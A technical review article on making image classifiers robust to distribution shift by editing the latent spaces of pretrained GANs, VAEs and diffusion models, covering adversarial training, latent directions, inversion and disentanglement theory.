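# Using the Latent Spaces of Pretrained Generative Models to Make Image Classifiers Robust to Distribution Shift

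## Distribution shift, generative models and separable factors

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns an image a label such as "cow" or "stop sign". Developers train it on labelled examples, and its accuracy often drops when the images it is given differ from those examples in lighting, weather, background or style. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data encountered in use a distribution shift, and they call maintaining accuracy despite such a shift out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. One family of methods uses a generative model, a network already trained to produce images, to add variation that the training set lacks, such as the same stop sign in snow or the same face under different lighting. Developers then train or test the classifier on these extra images. These methods assume that the factors that determine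 an image's label can stay fixed while everything else in the image changes.

### Why ordinary training carries no guarantee

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function gives a high number when the classifier labels an image wrongly and a low one when it labels it correctly, and training adjusts the network's weights w to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible. This average estimates the expected loss on new images. With enough data the estimate is good, but *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) notes that this guarantee holds only when training and deployment data are drawn independently from one distribution. If the distribution changes, the classifier may still do well, but ERM gives no reason to expect it.

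*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can reach a low training loss by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The correlation between landscape and label is spurious because it holds in the training data but not in general.

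Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of handwritten digits, half zeros and half ones, each coloured red or green. The label is the digit. Colour matches the label when a zero is red or a one is green, which is true of 900 images. A classifier that uses only colour, predicting zero for red and one for green, therefore scores 90%. If the pattern is reversed, so that 90% of zeros are green and 90% of ones are red, the same classifier scores 10%. If each image's colour is chosen by coin toss, it scores about 50%. Its accuracy always equals the share of images whose colour matches the label. A classifier that identifies digits perfectly by shape scores 100% on all three sets.

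In this clean version, a classifier that perfectly minimised the training loss would rely on shape, since shape gives no errors and colour gives a hundred. In practice a network may still rely on colour, because colour is easy to learn and gives the right label nine times in ten. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that spurious features are often simpler to detect than the real ones. Labels are also noisy, which limits how well shape can predict them. In their experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues divided MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two classes (0 to 4 and 5 to 9) and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. A network trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. The same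 procedure on greyscale images gave 73.5% and 73.0%. Colour was the better predictor in the training data, so relying on it was the correct way to minimise the training loss, as ERM requires.

The two versions of the digits also differ in the kind of shift. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, distinguish covariate shift, where the mix of images changes, from concept shift, where the probability of a label given the image changes. In the clean version, a red 1 always has the same label and only the number of red 1s varies, which is covariate shift. In the noisy version, the recipe implies that a red 7 is labeled "5 to 9" about 96% of the time in the second training set and 25% of the time in the test set, which is concept shift. The distinction matters below because the usual theory of generated variation covers only covariate shift.

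When the training data come from several known sources, such as hospitals that stain tissue samples differently, the problem takes the form of domain generalisation: training on several labelled domains so as to do well on a domain never seen in training. Robey and colleagues write it as a search for the classifier f whose loss is smallest in the worst domain,

min over f of max over e of E[loss(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)],

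where e runs over all possible domains and the developer has data from only a few. Generalising to arbitrary domains is impossible, they note, so every method must assume something about how the domains relate.

ERM can perform well under distribution shift even without a guarantee. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) traces the field to Blanchard and colleagues in 2011 and describes ERM's strong performance on data pooled from all domains as a persistent puzzle. In a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, no specialised algorithm beat well-tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average, so any method that uses generated images has to beat a strong, simple baseline. Recent results are harder to interpret because large pretrained models may have been trained on data from the supposedly unseen domain, a form of leakage that *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025)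 describes.

### Adversarial training, and why snow is not pixel noise

The mathematics for training against unwanted variation came from work on a different problem, that small changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a network mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard defence, adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, an inner step searches for the change δ, within a fixed bound, that raises the loss most. An outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image x + δ. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, no colour value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The inner step makes a series of small moves up the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and after each move it brings any value outside the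 bound back within it.

The method works against the type of attack it is designed for. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 87.3% accurate on untouched images and 45.8% accurate under a strong attack. *VanillaBench*, Bunzel's (2026) survey of 186 defended models, reports that by July 2026 the most robust CIFAR-10 model for the same attack bound reached 93.6% on untouched images and 75.28% under attack. That model still trails the best undefended classifier by 5.9 points on untouched images, and the average defended model in its class trails by 12.

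Snow does not fit this scheme. A flake in front of dark asphalt might raise a pixel's brightness from 60 to 230, a change of 170 where the bound permits 8, and a new background makes changes this large across most of the picture. A bound wide enough to admit snow would also admit images with no object left in them. Once every pixel may change by more than half the brightness range, as Mądry and colleagues observe, an adversary can turn any image into a uniform grey that no classifier can label. Snow is distinctive because a few quantities (how heavy it is, how fine, and which side it comes from) change many thousands of pixels together. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) describes the snowy versions of one photograph as a low-dimensional surface that extends far from the original in the space of all images, whereas the permitted pixel noise fills a small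 ball around it.

The evidence that resistance to pixel noise carries over to distribution shift is weak. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features, especially backgrounds, both in a linear model and on several image benchmarks. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found that noise bounded pixel by pixel can instead reduce this reliance when the spurious correlation is only moderate or the true feature is easy to separate. They showed this for linear classifiers on synthetic data, so it qualifies the earlier result but does not show that training with pixel noise dependably helps when the scene changes.

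### Generators and latent codes

Adding snow or a new background to an image requires a model that can generate it. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The code is often a few hundred numbers long, and the space of all such codes is the latent space. Nearby codes usually give similar images, so a small step in latent space can make a change that would otherwise require coordinated edits to thousands of pixels. The main kinds of generative model differ in how they learn this mapping and in what their codes look like.

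A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. Only the generator is useful here after training. StyleGAN, a GAN common in this literature, first converts the random numbers into an intermediate code, then feeds that code into layers that work at different resolutions. For faces, as Gowal and colleagues describe, the coarse layers affect attributes such as pose, and the fine layers mainly affect the colour scheme. A plain GAN has no direct way to compute the code for a photograph, so finding a code from which the generator reproduces a given real image is a separate task, called inversion.

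A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a built-in encoder that maps an image back to a distribution of possible codes, described by a mean and a spread. Its decoder, which is the generator, rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training penalises poor reconstruction and distributions that stray from a standard bell-shaped one, so that codes drawn from the standard distribution decode into plausible images. VAEs are weaker on picture quality, and *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a GAN because VAEs suit high-resolution images less well.

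A diffusion model is trained to remove noise. Training adds random noise to real images in varying amounts, up to the point where nothing of the picture remains, and the network learns to predict what was added. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) traces one origin of this approach to the VAE and describes another view of the process, in which a continuous transformation carries samples from a simple distribution to the distribution of the data. The latent code is less convenient here because the starting noise has as many numbers as the thing the network denoises (the image itself or, in many systems, a compressed version of it), and no short list of them represents lighting or season. Users mostly control such models through a text prompt or another added input.

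### Content and nuisance

The central assumption is that an image arises from two codes,

x = g(c, n),

where g is the generator, the content code c determines the label and the nuisance code n can change without changing the label. Gowal and colleagues state the second half as a condition on probabilities: P(y | c, n) = P(y | c). Once the content is known, the nuisance adds nothing about the label. In the clean digit example c is the shape and n the colour. If the condition holds, a developer can keep c, replace n with anything the generator accepts, and keep the label.

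The condition does not require content and nuisance to be statistically independent. It would be of little use if it did, because colour and shape go together in 90% of the training digits, and that dependence causes the harm. In the model of von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), from *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, content may influence style (their word for the part that varies), but changing the style does not change content. Timilsina and colleagues give illumination as a case where independence is unrealistic, since an object's illumination depends on the object. Many methods for learning the two codes from data still assume independence, which is one reason it is hard to obtain a generator whose codes separate content from nuisance.

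The split between content and style depends on the task as well as the image. Timilsina and colleagues treat faces of men and women as two domains, with expression as content and male or female characteristics as style. That suits a smile detector, but a classifier of sex would need the roles swapped. Somebody has to decide what may vary, and the decision can be wrong. The condition strictly fails in the noisy digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, who chose each colour based on the final label, so colour carries information about the label even when the shape is known. Recolouring those digits at random still removes the cue that fails in the test, but the justification is then a judgement that the link between colour and label will not last, rather than a fact about the training data.

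### One objective

With a generator and a split in hand, the change of nuisance can take the place that pixel noise had in adversarial training. Let G(x, δ) be a transformation model, a function that changes image x according to a nuisance parameter δ, and let Δ be the set of permitted values. Robey and colleagues propose to solve

min over w of E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(G(x, δ), y) ],

where E is the average over images and labels and the loss depends on the classifier's weights w. Each image enters training in the version that the current classifier handles worst, always with its original label. The images G(x, δ) for all δ in Δ form the perturbation set of x.

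Adversarial training and ordinary training are both special cases of this formula. If G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is the set of changes that move no pixel by more than ε, the formula gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. If Δ contains only zero, it gives ordinary training. For rotation, δ is an angle. For the background of a digit, δ can be three numbers for red, green and blue, and G a short program that repaints every nearly black pixel. No such program exists for snow, so G has to come from a generative model. We find the codes (c, n) of x and replace n with δ, which gives G(x, δ) = g(c, δ). Gowal and colleagues do this with StyleGAN in a method named AdvMix, and Robey and colleagues learn G from unlabelled images of both conditions.

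Random sampling replaces the maximum with an average,

min over w of E[ average over δ of loss(G(x, δ), y) ],

where δ follows some chosen distribution over Δ. This is data augmentation with a generator. In the digit example, count each error as a loss of 1. The colour-only classifier has a loss of 0.1 on the training data, 0.5 when a coin picks the colour and 1 when an adversary picks it, while the shape classifier has 0 throughout. Either objective exposes the shortcut. They part company over rare failures. If a classifier errs on one nuisance value in a hundred, the average loss is 0.01 and the worst-case loss is 1. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes a middle course for pixel noise, in which the classifier may fail on a small fraction ρ of the perturbations, on the ground that the strict maximum overcompensates for rare events.

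Unlike the average, the maximum bounds the loss in every domain at once. Robey and colleagues show that domain generalisation amounts to minimising the loss under the single worst setting of G, if each domain results from applying G to the same underlying images and the shift is purely covariate. Choosing the worst setting separately for each image gives a loss at least as high. A low value of the min-max objective therefore means that the loss is low in every domain G can produce, provided the search for the worst δ succeeds.

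Both provisos about G matter more than the choice between maximum and average. The cap holds only within the generator's coverage, the range of real-world variation it can produce, so a model of snow does not protect against fog. If some value of δ also changes the content, for example by turning a 3 into an 8, the original label "3" becomes wrong. This label leakage is more dangerous with worst-case search than with random sampling, because a good classifier has its highest loss on those mislabelled images.

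## How a pretrained generator is made to vary one factor

To compute g(c, δ), a developer has to know which numbers in the generator's latent code control nuisance factors, and a pretrained generator doesn't come with that information. GAN training only optimizes for realistic images, so it doesn't assign one number to lighting and another to the shape of a mouth. StyleGAN's architecture roughly separates the nuisance numbers from the rest. For other generators, or for finer control, developers search the latent space after training for useful directions or train a small addition to the network.

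### StyleGAN's layers and style mixing

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed where the code enters the network. In an ordinary GAN the random code z is the input to the first layer. StyleGAN instead starts every image from the same learned block of numbers. The code z, which has 512 numbers, goes through an eight-layer mapping network that outputs an intermediate code w, also 512 numbers long. Each of the generator's 18 layers (two for every resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024 pixels) then converts w into its own "style", a scale and a shift for each of the layer's feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers recording where in the image some pattern occurs. The layer applies the style to feature map xᵢ as

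scaleᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ) / (standard deviation of xᵢ) + shiftᵢ.

The subtraction and division remove the scale and shift left by the previous layer, so each style controls only one convolution before the next style replaces it. Changing the styles of a few layers therefore changes only some aspects of the image.

Style mixing uses this by feeding one image's w to some layers and another image's w to the rest. When Karras and colleagues copied the styles of the coarse layers (4×4 and 8×8) from face B into face A, the result had B's pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses, with A's colours. The middle layers (16×16 and 32×32) controlled smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The fine layers, from 64×64 up, controlled mainly the colour scheme and small-scale texture. In a generator trained on bedrooms, the coarse layers controlled the camera's viewpoint, the middle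 layers the furniture, and the fine layers colours and materials. A generator trained on only one code per image handles mixtures badly, so Karras and colleagues generated 90% of the images in training from two codes. This lowered the score of two-code mixtures from 8.22 to 5.11 on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, and left unmixed images at about 4.4.

Gowal and colleagues use the coarse styles as the content code c and the fine styles as the nuisance code n. For faces, n covers the layers at resolutions of 128×128 and above. This split needs no labels or search, but it assumes that the fine styles contain no information about the label. That assumption is reasonable for a smile detector but wrong for a classifier of hair colour. Mixing styles also cannot vary pose alone, because the layers that control pose also control face shape and eyeglasses.

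The numbers in z follow a fixed bell-shaped distribution, and each combination of factors has to occupy a share of that distribution equal to its frequency in the training data. If the training set has no long-haired men, no region of z can produce them, and the axes for hair length and masculinity have to bend to exclude that combination. The mapping network converts z into a code w, which has no prescribed distribution, so the network can straighten the axes. Karras and colleagues tested this by fitting a flat boundary in the latent space for each of 40 facial attributes and measuring how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once they knew which side of the boundary an image's code was on. A perfect score is 1. The z of an ordinary generator scored 10.78 and StyleGAN's w scored 3.79. Straight axes make it possible to change a factor by adding a fixed vector to w, but they do not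 supply missing data. w can contain regions that the mapping network never reaches, and the generator renders those regions badly.

### Finding directions

If a factor varies along a straight line, the edit is w′ = w + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. The main task is to find v.

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, use principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a cloud of points spreads most. They sample a million codes z, compute w for each, and collect the principal components as the columns of a matrix V. The edit is then

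w′ = w + Vx,

where x is a list of slider positions, all zero except those the user moves. For StyleGAN the computation takes about two minutes on a desktop computer. BigGAN, which generates images of a chosen class, has no intermediate code w, so Härkönen and colleagues find the components in the features of an early layer and use linear regression to find the matching directions U in z, which gives z′ = z + Ux. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, later applied such directions identically to every class to make training images.

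The leading components often mix factors. In the face model, the second component turned the head but also changed apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers gave a fairly pure rotation. Another component changed lighting together with age and hair style, and leaving out the first five layers removed most of the unwanted change. Some factors stayed mixed even when the edit was limited to certain layers. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, making it more family-style put it in woods or city streets, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. These pairings probably come from the generator's training photographs. A developer who hoped to stop a car-type classifier from relying on the link between car type and setting would find that the edited images reproduce it.

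A direction can also have different effects on different images. The wrinkle edit made adults look older but barely changed children. In BigGAN, a direction that made pictures bluer could suggest winter for one class and night for another.

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, dispense with sampling altogether. The first step in many generators is linear, y = Az + b, so moving z by αn changes y by αAn whatever the starting image. They look for the unit vector n that makes the length of An as large as possible. Setting the derivative of nᵀAᵀAn − λnᵀn to zero gives

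AᵀAn = λn,

so the best directions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues λ. A computer finds them from the trained weights in under a second.

Principal components and this closed form both rank directions by how much they change, without using labels, so they can miss a nuisance that alters only a small part of the picture. Shen and Zhou found no separate direction for eyeglasses in a face model. The closest one raised an attribute classifier's scores by 0.09 for glasses, 0.55 for being male and 0.46 for age.

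Supervision can identify a direction for a chosen attribute, but moving along that direction can change other attributes too. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces, scored each with an attribute classifier, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring images for an attribute such as age. They then trained a linear classifier on the codes of 70% of these images to tell the two groups apart. The direction v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The boundaries were over 95% accurate on the held-out images from the two extremes and over 75% accurate on all the remaining faces. In the same type of face model, moving along the eyeglasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.24 and the male score by 0.37. Older men were more likely to wear glasses in the real photographs, and the correlations between attributes in the generated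 faces closely matched those in the photographs.

Shen and colleagues reduce such leakage by projection. If v₁ is the direction to follow and v₂ the one to leave alone, both of length one, they use

v₁ − (v₁ᵀv₂)v₂.

Suppose a unit step towards "older" also moves the code 0.4 units towards "male". Subtracting 0.4 times the "male" direction from the "older" direction removes that movement. A developer can keep a label from changing in the same way, by finding the label's direction and projecting it out of every nuisance direction. This is guaranteed to work only to the extent that a linear model describes the attribute accurately. In StyleGAN's w space, the directions for different attributes were already almost perpendicular, so projection barely changed them, and ageing a face still tended to add glasses.

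*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) examines the individual style numbers, of which StyleGAN's successor StyleGAN2 has 9,088. On a measure of how nearly each number affects only one attribute, where the maximum is 1, the random code z scored 0.31, w scored 0.54 and the style numbers scored 0.75. To find the number that controls grey hair, a user supplies 10 to 30 pictures of grey-haired people. The method computes how far each style number in these pictures lies from its average over generated faces, and picks those that deviate strongly and consistently. Of 26 attributes, 16 had at least one such number. The other ten, including "young" and "chubby", probably had none because they consist of several visible changes at once. The 3,040 style numbers that only convert features into colours, a third of the total, altered colour but not shape. They are about the safest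 nuisance code that a pretrained GAN offers for a label that depends on shape alone.

### Features and sliders in diffusion models

A diffusion model has no short code of this kind, so developers work with the features inside its denoising network. In many models this network is a U-Net, which compresses the noisy image to a small grid of features and then expands it again. Adding a direction v to the features h at the network's narrowest point, at every denoising step, changes the finished image in a recognisable way, for instance by adding a smile. Kwon and colleagues, who proposed this, let the altered features affect only one part of each step, the network's estimate of the clean image. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that edits also work without that restriction, though more weakly. It also reports that h determines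 most of the high-level content but does not fully specify the image, so h cannot replace the whole latent code. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) separates directions that alter the whole image from directions that alter one region, which is useful when only the background may change.

The more common tool is a slider, a small set of extra weights with a strength control. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the network's weights θ fixed and trains a correction Δθ made of products of thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 4 needs 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The edited model uses θ + sΔθ, where s is the slider's position. *Concept Sliders* (2023) trains Δθ on pairs of images from before and after a change, so that the network learns to denoise the "before"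 image when s is negative and the "after" image when s is positive. In principle, Δθ learns only the difference between the two images, which becomes the slider's effect. Users can also define a slider with a pair of text prompts, or transfer a GAN direction to a diffusion model by taking the image pairs from StyleGAN.

A very small dataset can be enough to train an adapter. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains one for a newer image-editing model on a tiny set of scenes with their lamps on and off, and the sign of s then switches the lights on or off. Such pairs are easy to get for lamps, but before-and-after pictures for snow or age usually differ in other ways too, and the adapter also learns those differences.

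Recent work finds that sliders still mix factors. *CompSlider* (2025) trained a model with several sliders and found that the ordinary diffusion loss left them entangled. It attributes this to training data in which some pairs of attributes occur together more often than others, the same cause that Shen and colleagues identified in GANs in 2020. To reduce the entanglement, it adds a second loss that penalises a slider for changing other attributes. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) studies a related problem, erasing a concept from a model. For each concept, it generates 50 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and counts those whose internal activations are as close to a neighbouring concept's activations as the concept's own activations typically are to one another. The larger this overlap, the harder it is to remove one concept without damaging its neighbours. A slider that has to change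 one concept while keeping another fixed presumably meets the same obstacle, although Stable Diffusion v1.4 dates from 2022 and concepts may overlap less in newer models.

Another weakness is how sliders are scored. Researchers often use CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, to measure how much closer a slider moves the image to a description. *FreeSliders* (2025) shows that this score can be high even when the image changes abruptly at one slider position and hardly changes elsewhere. It proposes separate measures for how well the original image is preserved, how much the concept changes and how evenly it changes. Evenness matters for robustness work because a position meant as "light snow" is misleading if the picture goes from clear to blizzard in a single step.

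Users can limit the damage by applying the slider only in the later denoising steps, because the early steps set the layout and the later ones set the appearance. The baseline sliders in *CASL* (2026) become active only partway through denoising, and *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) also switches off its weather and style sliders in the early steps. At high strengths, some of the *CNS-Bench* images still failed to show the intended class and had to be filtered out.

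### Getting a real photograph into the generator

Inversion is the search for a code that reproduces a given photograph. It usually starts from an average code, generates an image, measures how the image differs from the photograph, adjusts the code to reduce the difference and repeats. Gowal and colleagues measure the difference using the squared difference between pixels and a perceptual loss. The perceptual loss compares the activations that the two images produce at three depths of VGG-16, a pretrained image classifier, so it responds to edges and textures as well as to exact pixel values. They run this search once for each image and store the codes.

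A code that reconstructs an image accurately can still be useless for mixing, because several codes give the same image. For example, if a toy generator outputs c + n, where n normally lies between −1 and 1, and the target is 5, the codes (c, n) = (5, 0) and (1, 4) both reproduce the target exactly. Replacing n with 0.5 gives 5.5 for the first code but 1.5 for the second, because the second stored part of the content in n. Similarly, the search for a StyleGAN code may use the fine styles to reproduce some of the shape of a mouth, and changing those styles then destroys the smile.

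To prevent this, Gowal and colleagues add a mixing loss. At every step of the search they take the current coarse styles ĉ, combine them with randomly drawn fine styles n′, and compare the resulting image with the photograph x as well. The full loss is

‖x̂ − x‖² + Σᵢ ‖Vᵢ(x̂) − Vᵢ(x)‖² + ⅕ Σᵢ ‖Vᵢ(g(ĉ, n′)) − Vᵢ(x)‖²,

where x̂ = g(ĉ, n̂) is the reconstruction and Vᵢ stands for the VGG-16 activations at depth i. In the toy example, with n′ = 0.5 and a plain squared difference, the last comparison gives 0.25 for the good code and 12.25 for the bad one. The term cannot fall to zero for real images, since the mixed picture ought to have different colours, which may be why it gets only a fifth of the weight.

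Inversion also trades accuracy against ease of editing. A single w has 512 numbers, too few to reproduce every detail of a photograph. Allowing each of the 18 layers its own w gives 9,216 numbers and a closer match, but the search can then settle on combinations that the generator never received in training. Wu and colleagues found that searching over the individual style numbers gave the most accurate reconstructions but the least natural edits, while searching in w gave the reverse. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) attributes the trade-off to how close the recovered codes lie to the w space, and trains an encoder, a network that predicts the code in one pass, to produce codes near that space.

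Photographs unlike the generator's training data are even harder to invert. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) shows failures on faces turned far to the side, on earrings and on the lettering on a hat. A less constrained search can reproduce even objects from classes absent from the generator's training data. But the codes it finds are of little use because, according to *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022), the usual directions no longer have their usual effects on them. Inversion is therefore most reliable when the generator and the classifier share their training data, as in Gowal and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, and least reliable for photographs from a new domain.

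Several methods get around these limits. Wu and colleagues start from an encoder's guess and refine it in 50 steps instead of a few thousand. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) finds an editable code in w, then adjusts the generator until that code reproduces the photograph. In diffusion models, a deterministic version of the denoising process can run backwards from a photograph to its starting noise. This noise code is long, which is inconvenient for editing but helps the model reconstruct the photograph accurately. *FLUID* (2025), a method for disguising faces, cites this accuracy as its reason for preferring diffusion models to GANs.

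Developers can also avoid inversion. Mao and colleagues and Dünkel and colleagues generate new images of a requested class and use that class as the label. Shen and colleagues generate faces before and after an edit, then train an image-translation network on the pairs so that it can edit photographs directly. Both methods carry the generator's errors into the new data. For example, if the direction used to age faces also adds glasses, the translation network will learn to add them too.

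### Checking that the label survives

The methods differ most in what they ask of the user before the edit and in how the user can check it afterwards.

| Method | What the user supplies | Usual check on unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Style mixing (Karras and colleagues) | A choice of layers | Knowledge of what each layer controls |
| Principal components (Härkönen and colleagues) | Names for the directions found | Looking at edited images |
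| Closed form (Shen and Zhou) | Names for the directions found | Looking at edited images, or attribute classifiers |
| Supervised boundary (Shen and colleagues) | A classifier for each attribute | Scoring images again after the edit |
| Single style numbers (Wu and colleagues) | 10 to 30 example images | Attribute classifiers |
| Sliders (*Concept Sliders*) | Two prompts or a few image pairs | Looking at images, or an automatic filter |

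A user who inspects edited images will notice a direction that usually changes the label, but can easily miss one that rarely does. If an edit makes the label wrong in 1% of images, a user who inspects 50 of them has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors. Random sampling would then produce wrong labels for 1% of the generated images, and worst-case search would produce them for far more.

Attribute classifiers can check thousands of images, but their scores can be misleading. Wu and colleagues push a face towards grey hair by a set amount and record how much the classifiers' scores for all other attributes change. If the smile classifier relies partly on skin tone, its score will fall after a harmless change of colour and may stay the same when the mouth changes. The check is least trustworthy when the checking classifier learned from the same biased photographs as the classifier the developer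 wants to repair. Dünkel and colleagues avoid part of this problem by building their filter from CLIP and DINOv2 (a network trained on images without labels) and by excluding any model trained on ImageNet, the dataset used to train the classifiers they test.

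## Whether latent factors separate, and whether separation helps

Editing a pretrained generator's latent code often changes more than the developer intended. For example, ageing a face adds glasses, and making a car sportier moves it to an open road. A disentangled code avoids this problem because separate parts of it control separate factors of the image. People often confuse two claims about disentanglement. The first is that a disentangled encoder helps a classifier, or any other predictor that takes the code as input, stay accurate under distribution shift. The second is that a disentangled generator makes better training images. Training on generated shifts depends only on the claim about generators, but several of the largest experiments tested the claim about encoders.

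### How much separation the methods need

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) observe in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentanglement has no single accepted definition. The shared intuition is that changing one true factor should change one number in the code. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) make this intuition precise in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. Let s be the list of an image's true factors and z = f(s) the model's code for that image. The code is disentangled if z can be reordered so that the Jacobian of f, the table of derivatives ∂zᵢ/∂sⱼ, is diagonal.

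The robustness methods need much less. If c is the true content and the generator's code has two parts, ĉ and n̂, the requirement is

∂c/∂n̂ = 0,

so that no change of the nuisance code n̂ alters the content. The numbers in ĉ may mix shape with size, and those in n̂ may mix lighting with weather, without making any label wrong. Some nuisance may even sit in ĉ. If the background does, it stays fixed when n̂ varies, which reduces coverage but leaves the labels correct.

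The common measures of separation are closer to the strict definition. Locatello and colleagues compare six, all of which require either many images with known factors or full control of the process that made the images.

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | How accurately a linear classifier can tell which factor was held fixed across a group of images |
| FactorVAE score | The same task, with a majority vote instead of a linear classifier |
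| Mutual information gap (MIG) | How much more the most informative number in the code reveals about a factor than the second most informative |
| Modularity | Whether each number in the code depends on at most one factor |
| DCI disentanglement | Whether each number in the code matters for predicting one factor or several |
| SAP score | The difference in prediction error between the two numbers that best predict a factor |

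All the measures except Modularity tended to rank models similarly, though how strongly they agreed varied between datasets. A code with a low score can still be safe for generating training images. For example, if two numbers in ĉ are equally informative about shape, and equally informative about size, the MIG for both factors is zero, yet varying n̂ changes neither factor. A high score can also mislead, because an average over many factors can hide one bad pair. Träuble and colleagues found that the standard measures, computed over all factors, failed to reveal the one pair that their models had mixed. A developer learns more by varying n̂ and counting how often the label changes.

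### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can find the true factors from images alone without further assumptions. Suppose there are at least two independent factors, with joint density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)⋯p(z_d). Then infinitely many invertible functions f leave the distribution of z unchanged but make every coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z. If a generator g makes images from z, a second generator can take f(z) as its input, undo f and then apply g, which produces the same images with the same frequencies. The images alone therefore can't determine which generator has the true factors as its inputs.

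Two Gaussian factors are enough to show this. Let z₁ be the curve of a mouth, with a smile whenever z₁ is positive, and let z₂ be the lighting. Both are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

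u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. Solving for the old factors gives z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. A step of 1 along u₁ therefore raises both the mouth curve and the lighting by 1/√2, or about 0.71.

A developer who mistakes u₁ for the lighting code will produce wrong labels. For example, a face with z₁ = −0.5 is not smiling. One step along u₁ raises z₁ to 0.21, so the generated face smiles but keeps the label "not smiling". If the developer instead replaces u₁ with a fresh random draw, the old and new values of z₁ have a correlation of 0.5. For Gaussians, the probability that their signs differ is arccos(0.5)/π = 1/3, so a third of the generated images have the wrong label.

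The same problem arises with any independent continuous factors. Transforming each factor into a Gaussian, rotating the Gaussians together, and then reversing the transformations mixes the factors without changing their distribution. But the theorem covers arbitrary generators, and Locatello and colleagues stress that real images may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. StyleGAN's layered architecture is one attempt to supply such structure.

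Locatello and colleagues tested six existing training objectives meant to encourage disentanglement by training more than 12,000 VAEs on seven datasets with known factors. They tried each objective at six strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. When the settings that scored best on one dataset and measure were used on another dataset and measure, they matched or beat randomly chosen settings in only 54.9% of trials. Without labels for the factors, a developer could not reliably identify the good training runs.

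### Conditions that restore identifiability

A model's factors are identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless differences such as order and scale. Most identifiability theorems require information beyond a single set of images. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) traces a central line of these results to Hyvärinen and colleagues (2019) and Khemakhem and colleagues (2020), who assume that the developer also observes another variable, such as the domain of each image. The factors must be independent within each domain, and their distributions must differ enough between domains.

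The rotation example shows why this helps. Suppose a second set of photographs, taken outdoors, has more varied lighting, so that z₂ has variance 4 while z₁ still has variance 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is half the difference between these variances, which is 0 in the first set and 1.5 in the second. The rotated factors are independent only in the first set, while the true factors are independent in both, so a method that requires independence in both sets can reject the rotation.

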